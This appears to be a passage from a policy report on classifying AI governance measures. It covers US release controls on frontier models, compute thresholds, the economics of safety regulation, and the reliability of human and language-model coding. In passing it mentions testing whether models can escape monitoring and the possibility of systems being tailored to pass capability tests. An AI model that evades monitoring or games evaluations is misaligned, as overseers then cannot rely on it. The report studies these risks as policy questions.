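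On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public. It said that the government had requested this and that it had told officials who the partners were. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

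### Does this amount to licensing?

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system and makes the case more fully in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but that the steps together work like one. The government decides what standard a model has to meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed other developers what might happen if they refused a request, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to one. Writers with other politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the supposedly voluntary programme as involuntary pre-approval.

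The silence test supports part of this argument. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, held it back for twelve days when officials asked, and went ahead after they agreed. During the delay, the model was in much the same position as a product awaiting a licence.

Anthropic's case fits the label less well, because a licence comes before an activity and Fable 5 was already public. If the power to pull a product afterwards were enough to make a system licensing, the EU's AI Act would be licensing too, since the Commission can have a model withdrawn. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the arrangement an arbitrary, after-the-fact kind of licensing. Its author also suspects that officials acted because of their feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. If so, the measure was closer to a punishment of one company than to a rule for an industry.

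Just Security, a law and policy site, also raised a legal objection. It argued that the president could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing by this order, which invokes no statute that would allow it, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The Commerce Department did have a statute for its export controls, but those controls have limits that a real licensing law would not need. LawAI notes that export rules generally don't reach software that its owner has published without restrictions. A developer that publishes its model weights this way could therefore probably escape the power used against Anthropic, even though its model might be just as dangerous.

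The disclaimer in the order shows what the order does not authorise, but not how officials behave under other powers. Japan's chip guidance in the 1980s was also formally voluntary, but a trade panel counted it as a restriction because companies followed it.

The June events look like licensing for GPT-5.6 and an emergency restriction for Anthropic's models. Two cases within a month are too few to show that a system exists. The best test would be for a developer to release a covered model without first offering it to the government. If the company faced no consequences, the framework would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper. Because the list of covered models is secret, outsiders may not notice such a test.

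Until then, the database needs three records. The framework is a voluntary agreement that is in force, but its text is unpublished. The measure against Anthropic is an export control on two named models that ran from 12 June to 1 July. The request to OpenAI is guidance that ran from 26 June to 8 July. The first and third records can include a "practice" field that reads "approval in effect, disputed" and cites Conner and Just Security for the two sides. No legal text supports a single record called "US frontier model licensing", but a record that relied only on the disclaimer would omit the most important thing that happened to American AI developers that month.

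### What a compute threshold measures

A training threshold counts operations, which engineers often estimate for the first phase of training with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the EU's threshold, and two trillion more tokens would put it over. Operations in later phases, such as reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good results on tasks, have to be counted separately.

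The total also depends on the bit length of the numbers used in the calculation, because training thresholds, unlike US chip controls, don't adjust for it. Suppose a developer runs 30,000 H200s for 60 days at 40% of their rated speed. The total is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations with 16-bit numbers and about 1.2 × 10²⁶ with 8-bit numbers. The same machines running for the same time could therefore put the model above or below California's threshold.

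### Why thresholds age

A fixed threshold gradually covers more models, because developers keep building bigger ones. Ansari reports that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer whose largest run just reached 10²⁵ operations would reach 10²⁶ about 20 months later, and smaller companies would follow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A rule written for a handful of companies could then apply to dozens. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

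Better methods let a developer build an equally strong model with fewer operations, so a compute threshold can exclude advanced models. According to Kaplan, a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

The statement is narrower than some readers thought, because "most" allows exceptions. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes the later phases of training, not just the first. A commenter there guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded that figure. If so, Anthropic's strongest models would be above California's threshold and many of its widely used ones below it.

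Compute thresholds can miss capable models, partly because later training phases add ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's example of three successive Claude Sonnet models that were nearly equal at predicting text after their first phase. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to reinforcement learning. Ball proposes regulating the companies at the frontier instead of their individual models. California does this in part by adding a revenue test for its heavier duties.

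These two effects have led to opposite advice. Ansari cites Erben and co-authors, who recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶. Anthropic, which supported California's law, has since June 2026 urged regulators to lower the American threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect the company more than most competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser, objects in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that a 10²⁵ cutoff would burden smaller developers, and puts leading models at around 10²⁷. His objection would be stronger if Anthropic's proposal covered every developer, but it covers only large ones, so much depends on how "large" is defined.

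In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) suggested a middle course in which regulators update the compute threshold and use other measures alongside it. Kaplan now favours testing what finished models can do, including whether they can escape monitoring, and giving outside evaluators access to the labs. The classified American test is also a capability threshold, though only for hacking. Capability thresholds should become outdated more slowly than compute thresholds, but they are harder to apply early because nobody can test a model before training it.

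Defining a category by a threshold can separate similar instruments. For example, a codebook that defined "frontier-model rules" as those for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would include California's law and leave out the EU's, although both make developers disclose information about powerful models. The name would also be misleading, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall outside the category. "Reporting duty" stays accurate however the technology changes. As with chip thresholds, the number belongs in the scope field, here with a note of which training phases count towards it.

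Even a well-kept scope field gets a new entry only when a legislature amends a threshold, not when the law's coverage shrinks because developers have become more efficient. A study comparing safety incidents in 2025 and 2027 might treat California's rule as constant from January 2026 onwards, though the share of strong models it covers could be very different by the end of the study period. A dated list of covered models would help, but for now most entries would have to be "unknown" because the leading labs usually keep their training compute secret.

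## Placing measures whose aim is safety

Suppose a government required developers to get approval before training any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. On the OECD list, this rule would fall under science and technology regulation, beside bioethics law. The UN trade classification doesn't cover it, because it doesn't concern goods. Safety standards for imported chips, however, would go in its chapter B, technical barriers to trade. Under the codebook of Juhász and colleagues, either measure would count as "other intention", together with sanctions on Russia and tariffs meant to raise revenue.

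These labels are correct under each scheme's rules. Innovation schemes classify ways to increase innovation, trade schemes classify distortions of trade, and industrial-policy codebooks identify attempts to change what an economy produces. Their designers needed to set safety rules aside but had no need to distinguish among them. Anyone using the same data to find out what governments are doing about the dangers of AI therefore has to search a leftover category, a list of trade barriers and many blank cells.

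### Spillovers and external harm

Innovation policy and safety policy rest on the same economic argument, applied to benefits in one case and harms in the other. Companies do too little research when other people can learn from it without paying, which economists call a knowledge spillover, and this justifies a subsidy. Restraint is justified when an activity harms third parties, because a company that doesn't bear all of the harm will do too much of it. A single training run can both create knowledge spillovers and harm third parties.

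Suppose a run is worth 100 to its developer and carries a 1% chance of causing a loss of 20,000 to other people. The expected harm is 200, so the net social value is −100. A developer that bears none of the loss will go ahead anyway. A ban would leave society better off by 100, but a scheme that records only lost innovation would show the ban as a loss of 100.

Spillovers can change the result. If other researchers learned something worth 60 from the run, the run's net value would rise to −40, and it would break even at a 0.8% chance of disaster. Nobody can measure such chances that finely, so two economists could agree on every other number and still disagree about whether to allow the run. Coders don't have to settle this, because they only need to record that the government acted to reduce the harm.

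Requiring safeguards may be better than either a ban or inaction. Suppose safeguards costing 20 would cut the chance of disaster to 0.2%. The expected harm would fall to 40, and the run would be worth 100 − 20 − 40 = 40 to society. An innovation scheme would count only the 20 that the safeguards cost.

A government could also charge for the risk through a Pigouvian tax, a tax on transactions that harm third parties. A tax equal to the expected harm would be 200 without the safeguards and 40 with them, so the developer would install them and proceed. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a tax on the number of operations a company uses. That tax would be crude for safety purposes, because a careful run and a reckless run of the same size would be taxed the same amount.

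Lawsuits could have the same effect if developers could pay the damages. But a company with assets of 5,000 can lose at most that much, so its expected loss from the unsafe run is only 50, and it still expects to gain from it. This is a standard reason for imposing safety rules before any harm occurs.

### Economic and social regulation

Regulatory economists have long distinguished economic regulation, which controls prices, output or entry to a market, from social regulation, which protects health, safety or the environment, usually across many industries. Setting electricity tariffs and limiting the number of airlines on a route are economic regulation, as would be a limit on one company's share of a country's cloud capacity. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities would be social regulation.

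Economic and social regulation seem to affect innovation differently. Bornstein and Bedi cite Broughel and Hahn, who reviewed cross-country studies and concluded that economic regulation impedes competition and, through it, innovation. They also cite Michael Porter's argument that good environmental rules, which are social regulation, push companies to use resources better and keep innovating. The Porter hypothesis concerns rules that reward efficiency, so it applies more readily to a tax or a tradable permit than to a ban.

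Estimates of the total cost of regulation are less useful here. One study that Bornstein and Bedi cite found that regulatory restrictions reduced economic growth by about 0.8% a year between 1980 and 2012. Another linked a 10% increase in a US state's restrictions to a 0.37% fall in its real output. These totals don't separate social from economic regulation, and output figures omit most of the harm that rules prevent. In the training-run example, output figures would include the lost 100 but not the avoided risk.

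Evidence on AI rules is even thinner. Bignami and co-authors, also cited by Bornstein and Bedi, found that companies spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the EU's AI Act, not counting certification. That is trivial for a company training the largest models but a burden for a start-up. This figure doesn't measure how much the rules reduced invention.

Chip export controls fit neither half of the division well, so coders need a separate label for security. The controls limit who may buy chips, like economic regulation, but the US government doesn't use them to manage the chip market. They also don't protect the public from a product the way a car safety standard does.

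### Safety, security and competitiveness

A measure has a safety aim if it is meant to reduce harm from AI systems, whoever builds them. It has a security aim if it is meant to deny a capability to a rival or hostile actor, or to protect the state. It has a competitiveness aim if it is meant to help domestic companies win customers or keep a technical lead.

Safety and security are easy to confuse because they can involve the same harm. Reporting on the November 2026 rule, Johnson linked it to growing concern about AI's role in hacking and bioweapon design, two dangers that a safety rule might address. But according to the passage Johnson quotes, the rule's restrictions are meant to hinder companies "headquartered in countries of concern" from training advanced models, while an American company could train the same model on the same chips.

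A useful test is how a measure treats domestic companies that engage in the conduct it covers. A safety rule normally binds them, a security rule often exempts them, and a competitiveness measure helps them. By this test, the November rule's five-country requirement is not a safety measure, since it exempts customers with American headquarters. The test can fail, for instance when a security rule makes domestic developers protect their model weights from foreign spies. The coder then has to consider whose conduct the government fears.

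Unlike the other two aims, safety also has a meaning in engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe risk thresholds as the level of risk a society is willing to withstand. The first risk analyses, such as those for nuclear systems during the Cold War, established thresholds that engineers still use to judge critical systems. Governments have not agreed on comparable thresholds for AI.

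The risk limits under discussion for AI are far looser than existing ones in other fields. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation, notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Its example of a limit for an AI company is a 1% risk per month of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. If the risk stayed at that limit, it would add up to about 11% over a year. Two governments could both adopt "safety limits" that tolerate very different risks, so the record should include the tolerated risk whenever a government states one.

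Economists tend to treat security as one more reason for industrial policy. Quah's preliminary draft, *Correlating Economic and National Security Under Intensifying Great Power Rivalry* (2025), lists it among the goals of industrial policy, beside exports, jobs and clean energy. The draft also uses NIPO data to tabulate the reasons governments cited for subsidies announced in 2024. They cited strategic competitiveness for $545 billion and national security or geopolitics for $102 billion, with some subsidies counted under more than one reason. Trade data can therefore already distinguish security from competitiveness, but safety still needs a place in the classification.

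### One tool, several aims

Governments could use almost any tool for any of these aims. For example, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring frontier developers to use at least 25% of their compute for safety research or donate it to safety nonprofits, and to use at least 70% to serve outside customers. This would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

An official would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the proposal would instead require developers to publish the results of the reserved work and most of its code. A company that used the reserved compute to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum reserved share would start at about 5% and rise if the rule produced useful safety work without too much progress in capabilities. The proposal acknowledges that companies might keep their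 best models out of the research for fear of leaking secrets.

Auditors would also need to know how each company allocates its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of that allocation, which suggests a developer can produce the figure. The disclosure is voluntary, and a regulator would want an independent check.

Tradable compute allowances are another versatile tool. In a cap-and-trade system, a government limits the total amount of an activity, issues allowances that add up to the limit, and lets companies buy and sell them. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes such a system for high-stakes training runs. Developers would need allowances for the compute they used, multiplied by a risk factor based on independent evaluations. A factor of 0.5 would halve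 the allowances a run needed and a factor of 2 would double them, so safeguards that lowered the factor would save the developer money.

Christoph admits that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their work into runs too small to count. The risk factor partly addresses the first problem, but it shifts much of the difficulty to the evaluators. If they underestimate a model's danger, the developer gets a discount on the kind of run the cap was meant to limit.

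Bornstein and Bedi want allowances for different reasons, namely lower emissions and better access for academics and small companies. Their allowances would cover only inference and would limit power use. Each company would receive

A = O × B × C

where O is the company's usual number of operations, B is a benchmark for power per operation, and C is an adjustment that the regulator can make. Suppose C is 1 and a company needs only half the benchmark power per operation. It could run twice its usual number of operations, or sell half its allowances. That is a sensible reward for saving energy, but a safety regulator wouldn't want to let a developer double its computing just because its machines were efficient.

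Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies in their model would use less compute under trading. Without it, a company's best number of operations is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

where a is the cost of an operation and k describes how quickly errors fall as the company uses more compute. With trading, the price of an allowance, b, adds to the cost:

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If k is 1 and an allowance costs as much as the operation itself, use falls by about 29%. The result holds for any positive price, so a tax of the same size would have the same effect. The model takes the price as given, so a regulator can't use it to decide how tight the cap should be.

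The table shows how each tool could serve each aim. The entries under safety come from published proposals, and denying chips to a rival's data centres is current US policy. The other entries are hypothetical.

| Tool | Safety | Security | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved compute | A minimum share for published safety research | Machine time for defence work | Machine time for domestic start-ups |
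| Tradable allowances | Permits weighted by risk | Permits that only companies from allied countries may hold | Extra free permits for domestic companies |
| Export control | Limits on chip supply worldwide to prevent dangerous training runs | Chips denied to a rival's data centres | Chips withheld so that domestic companies can win foreign customers |

The export control with a safety aim is part of a larger proposal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a global system that combines export controls, production caps and licences to stop the training of dangerously powerful models.

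A government can also pursue safety by offering companies something they want. Ball proposes that developers who accept oversight by government-authorised private bodies receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. In the training-run example, if the disaster came from a customer's misuse, this protection would remove the expected loss of 50 that the developer faced in court. The exchange would therefore reduce harm only if the private bodies required real safeguards. A coder who looked for safety aims only among prohibitions and licences would miss this proposal.

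A compute cap aimed at safety could still achieve little. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists past improvements in training methods and calculates how many needed less compute than various caps would have allowed. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically.

### The argument of "The LLM Mirage"

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that US officials based chip controls on compute as a measure of danger because they could count it. According to the paper, they never settled what the "weaponisation" of AI they wanted to prevent meant, so limiting compute gradually became the goal itself.

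Gupta and Reddie argue that economic interests take over when a rule doesn't define the harm it is meant to prevent. When the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, it stressed the burden on American industry and the damage to diplomatic relations, but didn't discuss whether the weapons risks behind the rule had changed. The government then allowed H200 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. In their view, nobody had to show that misuse had become less likely because no harm had been defined, and the debate became a negotiation over private interests. They add that rules based on infrastructure give more influence to the few companies that own it.

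Gupta and Reddie also argue that compute limits miss many actual weapons. The Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on Nvidia boards roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with US controls. Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by intent and demonstrated capability, test systems on specific dangerous tasks, and base chip thresholds on the results. They acknowledge that companies could tailor their systems to such tests.

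Some evidence suggests a drift towards commerce, but the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn after a change of administration, which explains part of the reversal, and the November 2026 rule has since tightened controls on security grounds. These changes still support the narrower claim that governments can easily renegotiate thresholds. Jenkins (2026) shares the concern about business influence but draws the opposite conclusion. *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* criticises the government for relaxing chip controls to suit business and argues for keeping them.

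*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using chips to verify international agreements, gives the best technical reply. More efficient methods let people with few chips build better models, but they usually help those with many chips too. The actors with the most compute should therefore stay ahead, and they can use their stronger models to develop defences. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds that a training threshold can serve as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. Models above it would be examined more closely, but not presumed harmful.

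How well this reply works depends on the policy's aim. If a government worries about new dangers from the most capable models, compute is a reasonable first filter, because those models have tended to use a lot of it. The reply is less helpful if the government wants to prevent an enemy army from getting targeting software, because a small model on a drone doesn't need many chips. Gupta and Reddie limit their argument to weapons and don't claim that compute is irrelevant. Their criticism is therefore much stronger against a security threshold than against a safety threshold.

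Even as a filter, a compute threshold may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. At the fast end, the same drop would take about seven months. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, compute rules would probably become unworkable. backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may already be close to dangerous, given how little compute most recent Claude models needed. This inference relies on one company's figures, and other developers may train less efficiently.

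Companies have started to discuss limits that don't depend on compute. Kaplan says that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first phase of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The aim is plainly safety, but a company's promise is not an act of government, so such a limit would get a record only if a law or an official agreement adopted it.

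### Four ways to record a safety aim

Safety measures could plausibly fit into a classification in four ways, and a measure with mixed aims is the best test of them. Suppose Congress enacted the 25% minimum for safety research and gave the same reasons as the AI Futures Project. The main reason is to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, which is a safety aim. The group also has a security aim, which is to slow China by leaving Chinese companies with weaker American models to copy and less advanced algorithms to steal.

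Using the existing regulation category for safety measures would make a count of "regulation" a poor guide to safety policy. The count would combine a required minimum for safety research with many unrelated rules, such as data protection laws, and it would leave out some of the most relevant spending, such as public grants for the same research. The category is still the easiest solution, because coders would quickly agree on it and nobody would have to change older records.

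Adding a safety category would make the measure easy to find. However, most other categories in an innovation list are policy tools, so a grant for safety research would fit two categories. The safety label would also hide the measure's security aim, and if the codebook didn't specify which aim took priority, some coders would file the measure under security instead.

A database could instead allow several aims per instrument. The minimum would then count as both safety and security, and coders wouldn't have to choose between them. Coders might assign too many aims unless they cite a passage for each. A bigger weakness is that the aims don't show whom a measure affects. An export ban meant to stop dangerous training abroad and deny chips to a rival would get the same two labels as the minimum, although it would bind exporters and foreign buyers rather than American AI developers.

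The fourth solution is to record the tool, aim and direction separately. Direction means whether the measure promotes or restrains an activity, and whose activity it is. The 25% minimum promotes safety research by frontier developers and restrains their capability research, so the direction field must accept two entries. It also needs the value "neither" for measures such as a simple reporting duty. An amendment can tighten or loosen a rule without changing its direction. The January 2026 licence policy loosened the controls on H200s, but those controls still restrain Chinese buyers.

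Quah makes a similar distinction in a model of security policy. Industry-enabling policies strengthen both security and the economy, while industry-disrupting ones strengthen security at the economy's expense. In the model, a government with little concern about security uses only enabling policies. Once its concern passes a certain level, disrupting policies appear suddenly rather than gradually. To test this prediction, researchers would need a record of whether each policy enables or disrupts industry.

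Quah's categories also show why coders should classify a measure's direction by legal duties, not economic effects. The draft paper gives subsidies for technologies with civilian and military uses as an example of enabling policy, but its table of evidence lists subsidies under disrupting policy. Either classification could be right, depending on how a subsidy affects the rest of the economy. If coders go by legal duties, US chip controls count as restraining Chinese buyers even if the controls pushed DeepSeek to develop more efficient methods, as Bornstein and Bedi argue.

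| Solution | Entry for the 25% minimum | Coverage | Repeatability | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulation category | Science and technology regulation | Misses safety grants and legal protections | High | Little beyond the broad tool |
| New safety category | Safety | All tools, but overlaps with the tool categories | Low for mixed aims without a priority rule | One aim |
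| Several aims | Safety; security | All tools and aims | Moderate, better with supporting passages | All stated aims, but not who is affected |
| Separate tool, aim and direction | Minimum share of compute; safety and security; promotes safety research and restrains capability research by frontier developers | All tools and aims | High for tool, moderate for aim and direction | Most |

The repeatability ratings are judgements based on each scheme's structure, not measurements. More fields give coders more chances to disagree. If two coders agreed on each of three fields 90% of the time, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on the whole record only about 73% of the time. But if they disagreed only about a measure's aim, their entries for its tool and direction would still match, so many users could ignore the disagreement.

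The fourth solution is the best choice for a general database, provided the aim field accepts several entries. Users can also reproduce the other three solutions from it by converting the records to "regulation", selecting everything with a safety aim, or listing all the aims. It takes more work per record, so a small project that only needs to count safety rules could reasonably keep an existing scheme and add a yes-or-no field for safety.

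### The risk of excusing protectionism

Some critics would object that an official-looking "safety" label lets governments protect their own companies under a respectable name. *Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?* (Wilkins, 2026) already makes this complaint about security, arguing that American lawmakers use vague talk of national security to hide a defence of the country's economic dominance. Wilkins infers this motive from the wider rivalry with China, which is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove it. But a government could easily use "safety" in the same way.

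Gupta and Reddie argue that pursuing safety by keeping compute scarce amounts to enforced technological underdevelopment for the Global South, because it leaves local companies dependent on foreign services. A safety rule can also protect large companies from smaller domestic competitors when only the large ones can afford to comply.

Trade law faces the same problem, and it takes safety into account. Article XX of the GATT lets members restrict trade when this is necessary to protect human life or health, but not in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries or "a disguised restriction on international trade". A government can invoke safety as its purpose, but the design of the measure has to support that claim.

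A database can follow the same approach by recording the stated aim, direction and inferred aim in separate fields. For example, a country might ban AI chips that lack a safety certificate but issue certificates only to domestic manufacturers. A single safety category would not distinguish this ban from a testing rule that applies to every manufacturer. With separate fields, the ban's stated aim would still be safety, but its direction would be "restrains foreign chipmakers", and the certificate rule would support an inferred aim of protecting domestic industry.

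Leaving out the safety label would also favour one side, because genuine safety rules would then appear only as barriers or lost innovation. Listing safety as a stated aim is not an endorsement, but coders should name the harm the government says it wants to prevent. Any published count of safety measures should separate those that apply to both domestic and foreign companies from those that apply only to foreign ones.

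## Checking whether the classification holds up

Two readers can use the same codebook and assign different labels, so the usual check is to have two coders label the same instruments independently and compare their answers before discussing any of them. Agreement shows that the rules are clear enough to apply consistently, though both coders could still be making the same mistake. A separate check is to reclassify the instruments under a different scheme and see whether the study's conclusions still hold.

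### Two coders and a rare label

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 instruments has a safety aim. They agree on 96 and split the other 4 evenly.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 2 | 2 |
| Coder A: no | 2 | 94 |

Raw agreement is the share of instruments that got the same answer from both coders, here 0.96. That sounds excellent, but when almost every answer is "no", two people can match most of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for this with the same formula:

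coefficient = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is raw agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two coefficients differ only in how they calculate C.

For kappa, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets out,

C = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of instruments to which each coder said yes. Both shares are 0.04, so C is 0.9232 and kappa is 0.0368 / 0.0768, or about 0.48.

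For AC1 with a yes-or-no label,

C = 2q(1 − q)

where q is the average of the two shares. That makes C 0.0768 and AC1 0.8832 / 0.9232, or about 0.96.

Kappa estimates chance agreement by assuming that each coder guesses at random but keeps their own rate of yes and no answers. If each says no 96% of the time, they will agree by chance on about 92% of instruments, which leaves only 8 percentage points for agreement beyond chance. The coders achieved roughly half of those. AC1 assumes much less guessing when nearly all the answers are the same. Its chance-agreement term, C, cannot exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, and is close to zero for a rare label.

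Both coefficients can mislead, as two small changes to the example show.

| Case | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Coder A changes one disputed "no" to "yes" | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Coder A says yes to 4, coder B never says yes | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |

Changing one answer in a hundred moves kappa from "moderate" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, which many researchers use even though Landis and Koch admitted it was arbitrary. AC1 has the opposite weakness, because a coder who never found the label gets the same 0.96.

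The Landis and Koch scale doesn't suit AC1, because AC1 and kappa aren't comparable, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder scored 0.565 on kappa and 0.757 on AC1 for the same diagnoses. On the Landis and Koch scale, the first score is moderate agreement and the second is substantial. A database's codebook could therefore seem to have improved when only the coefficient had changed.

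Best practice is to report raw agreement, both coefficients and the four counts for every label. The counts matter most, because readers can calculate the other figures from them. They also show that both coders marked only 2 of the 6 instruments that at least one coder marked as safety measures. Anyone planning to search the database for safety measures needs to know this, and none of the three statistics shows it.

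The test sample also has to contain enough examples of the label. A label that applies to 4% of instruments will appear in only about one of every 25 sampled. Coders can add likely cases to the sample, but kappa depends on how common the label is, so the result will no longer describe the whole database.

### AGORA's reliability test

In AGORA's normal process, a second annotator reviews the first one's codes and discusses any disagreements, so their judgments aren't independent. To test reliability, Arnold and colleagues gave the same 21 documents to two separate pairs, each with an annotator and a reviewer, and compared the pairs' finished codes. Agreement, measured by AC1, averaged 0.83 across the 77 codes and ranged from 0.43 to 1.

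The published statistics may be mislabelled. Arnold and colleagues also report an average of 91.4 and a minimum of 71.4 for Guilford's g, a coefficient equal to twice the raw agreement minus one. If those figures are actually raw agreement percentages, g would average 0.83 with a minimum of 0.43, exactly the values given for AC1. The true average AC1 would then be somewhat higher, because g always sets chance agreement at 0.5, the maximum possible under AC1. On the worst code, the pairs would have agreed for 15 of the 21 documents.

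Under either reading, the range is more useful than the average. Someone studying a single tag needs that tag's own score, because an average of 0.83 doesn't help if the tag scored 0.43. A perfect score can also mean little, because it may be based on very few documents. Documents in AGORA had 10.2 codes on average in 2024, so a typical code would have applied to about three of the 21 test documents, and some may have applied to none.

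A single annotator decides whether to admit a document to the archive, and the test also left out that decision. For compute policy, it may matter more than any tag, because it determines whether chip subsidies appear in the archive at all.

### Coding by language model

Language models can code far more documents than a team of annotators, and researchers have begun to use them on policy databases. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to the OECD and European Commission survey from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with those from officials. The model filled in the survey using web pages that the officials had cited. The comparison covered 845 initiatives in Canada, Finland, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Türkiye, and the experiments cost about €447.

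At least one of GPT-4o's labels matched an official's in 85% of initiatives for policy instruments, 95% for target groups and 84% for themes. This is a lenient test, because a model that assigns more labels has more chances to match. GPT-4o assigned 2,336 instrument labels and officials assigned 1,281, so at least 45% of the model's labels had no counterpart. Some of the extra labels may be correct, since an official filling in a long survey might skip minor instruments. But a count of instruments based on the model's labels would be nearly twice as high as one based on the officials' labels.

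Agreement depended heavily on how clearly the survey defined each label. Among instrument types, agreement was highest for tax relief for business research and lowest for procurement programmes.

Cole and colleagues then trained several models on GPT-4o's labels, and the best reproduced them with a score of 98 out of 100. The score shows that the labels follow a learnable pattern, but it isn't evidence that they are correct, because the models were learning to copy GPT-4o.

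A small validation sample can miss a serious error. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes a joint project with MIT that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The team then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code more than 950 AGORA documents. One of the main findings was that "governance failure" was among the risks the documents seemed to cover most. But MIT warns against relying on this result because the model didn't interpret the label accurately enough.

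Safety and national security are especially hard to separate consistently. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* used three models to sort 883 AGORA documents by their dominant goal. The models gave broadly similar totals for antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, but differed on whether documents belonged under safety or national security. The paper's own model measures how closely a text's wording matches a definition. It can't detect whether a provision promotes, restricts or exempts something, so it couldn't be used to fill in a direction field.

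Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that human labels often don't deserve to be the standard in comparisons like these. The three of them and 13 language models separately labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same codebooks. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient, which works with more than two coders.

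| Tasks | Agreement among humans | Agreement between humans and models, except the oldest |
|---|---|---|
| Seven on which humans agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven on which humans agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models' labels also differed most on the texts where the human coders disagreed. This is good evidence that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts or rules. It is weaker evidence that models can replace a trained team, because the human coders had no practice round and worked from codebooks reconstructed from published articles. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that trained coders would probably have agreed more.

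Agreement among models is not enough to validate a label. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a study of the instruction files that programmers write for AI assistants, found kappas of 0.67 to 0.80 between models but only 0.46 to 0.52 between models and humans. All three models came from Anthropic, so they may have shared labeling tendencies that the human coders lacked.

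A sensible procedure is to have models from several developers code every record, and have people code a random sample and review the records on which the models disagree. The random sample is essential because reviewing disagreements won't catch errors that all the models make.

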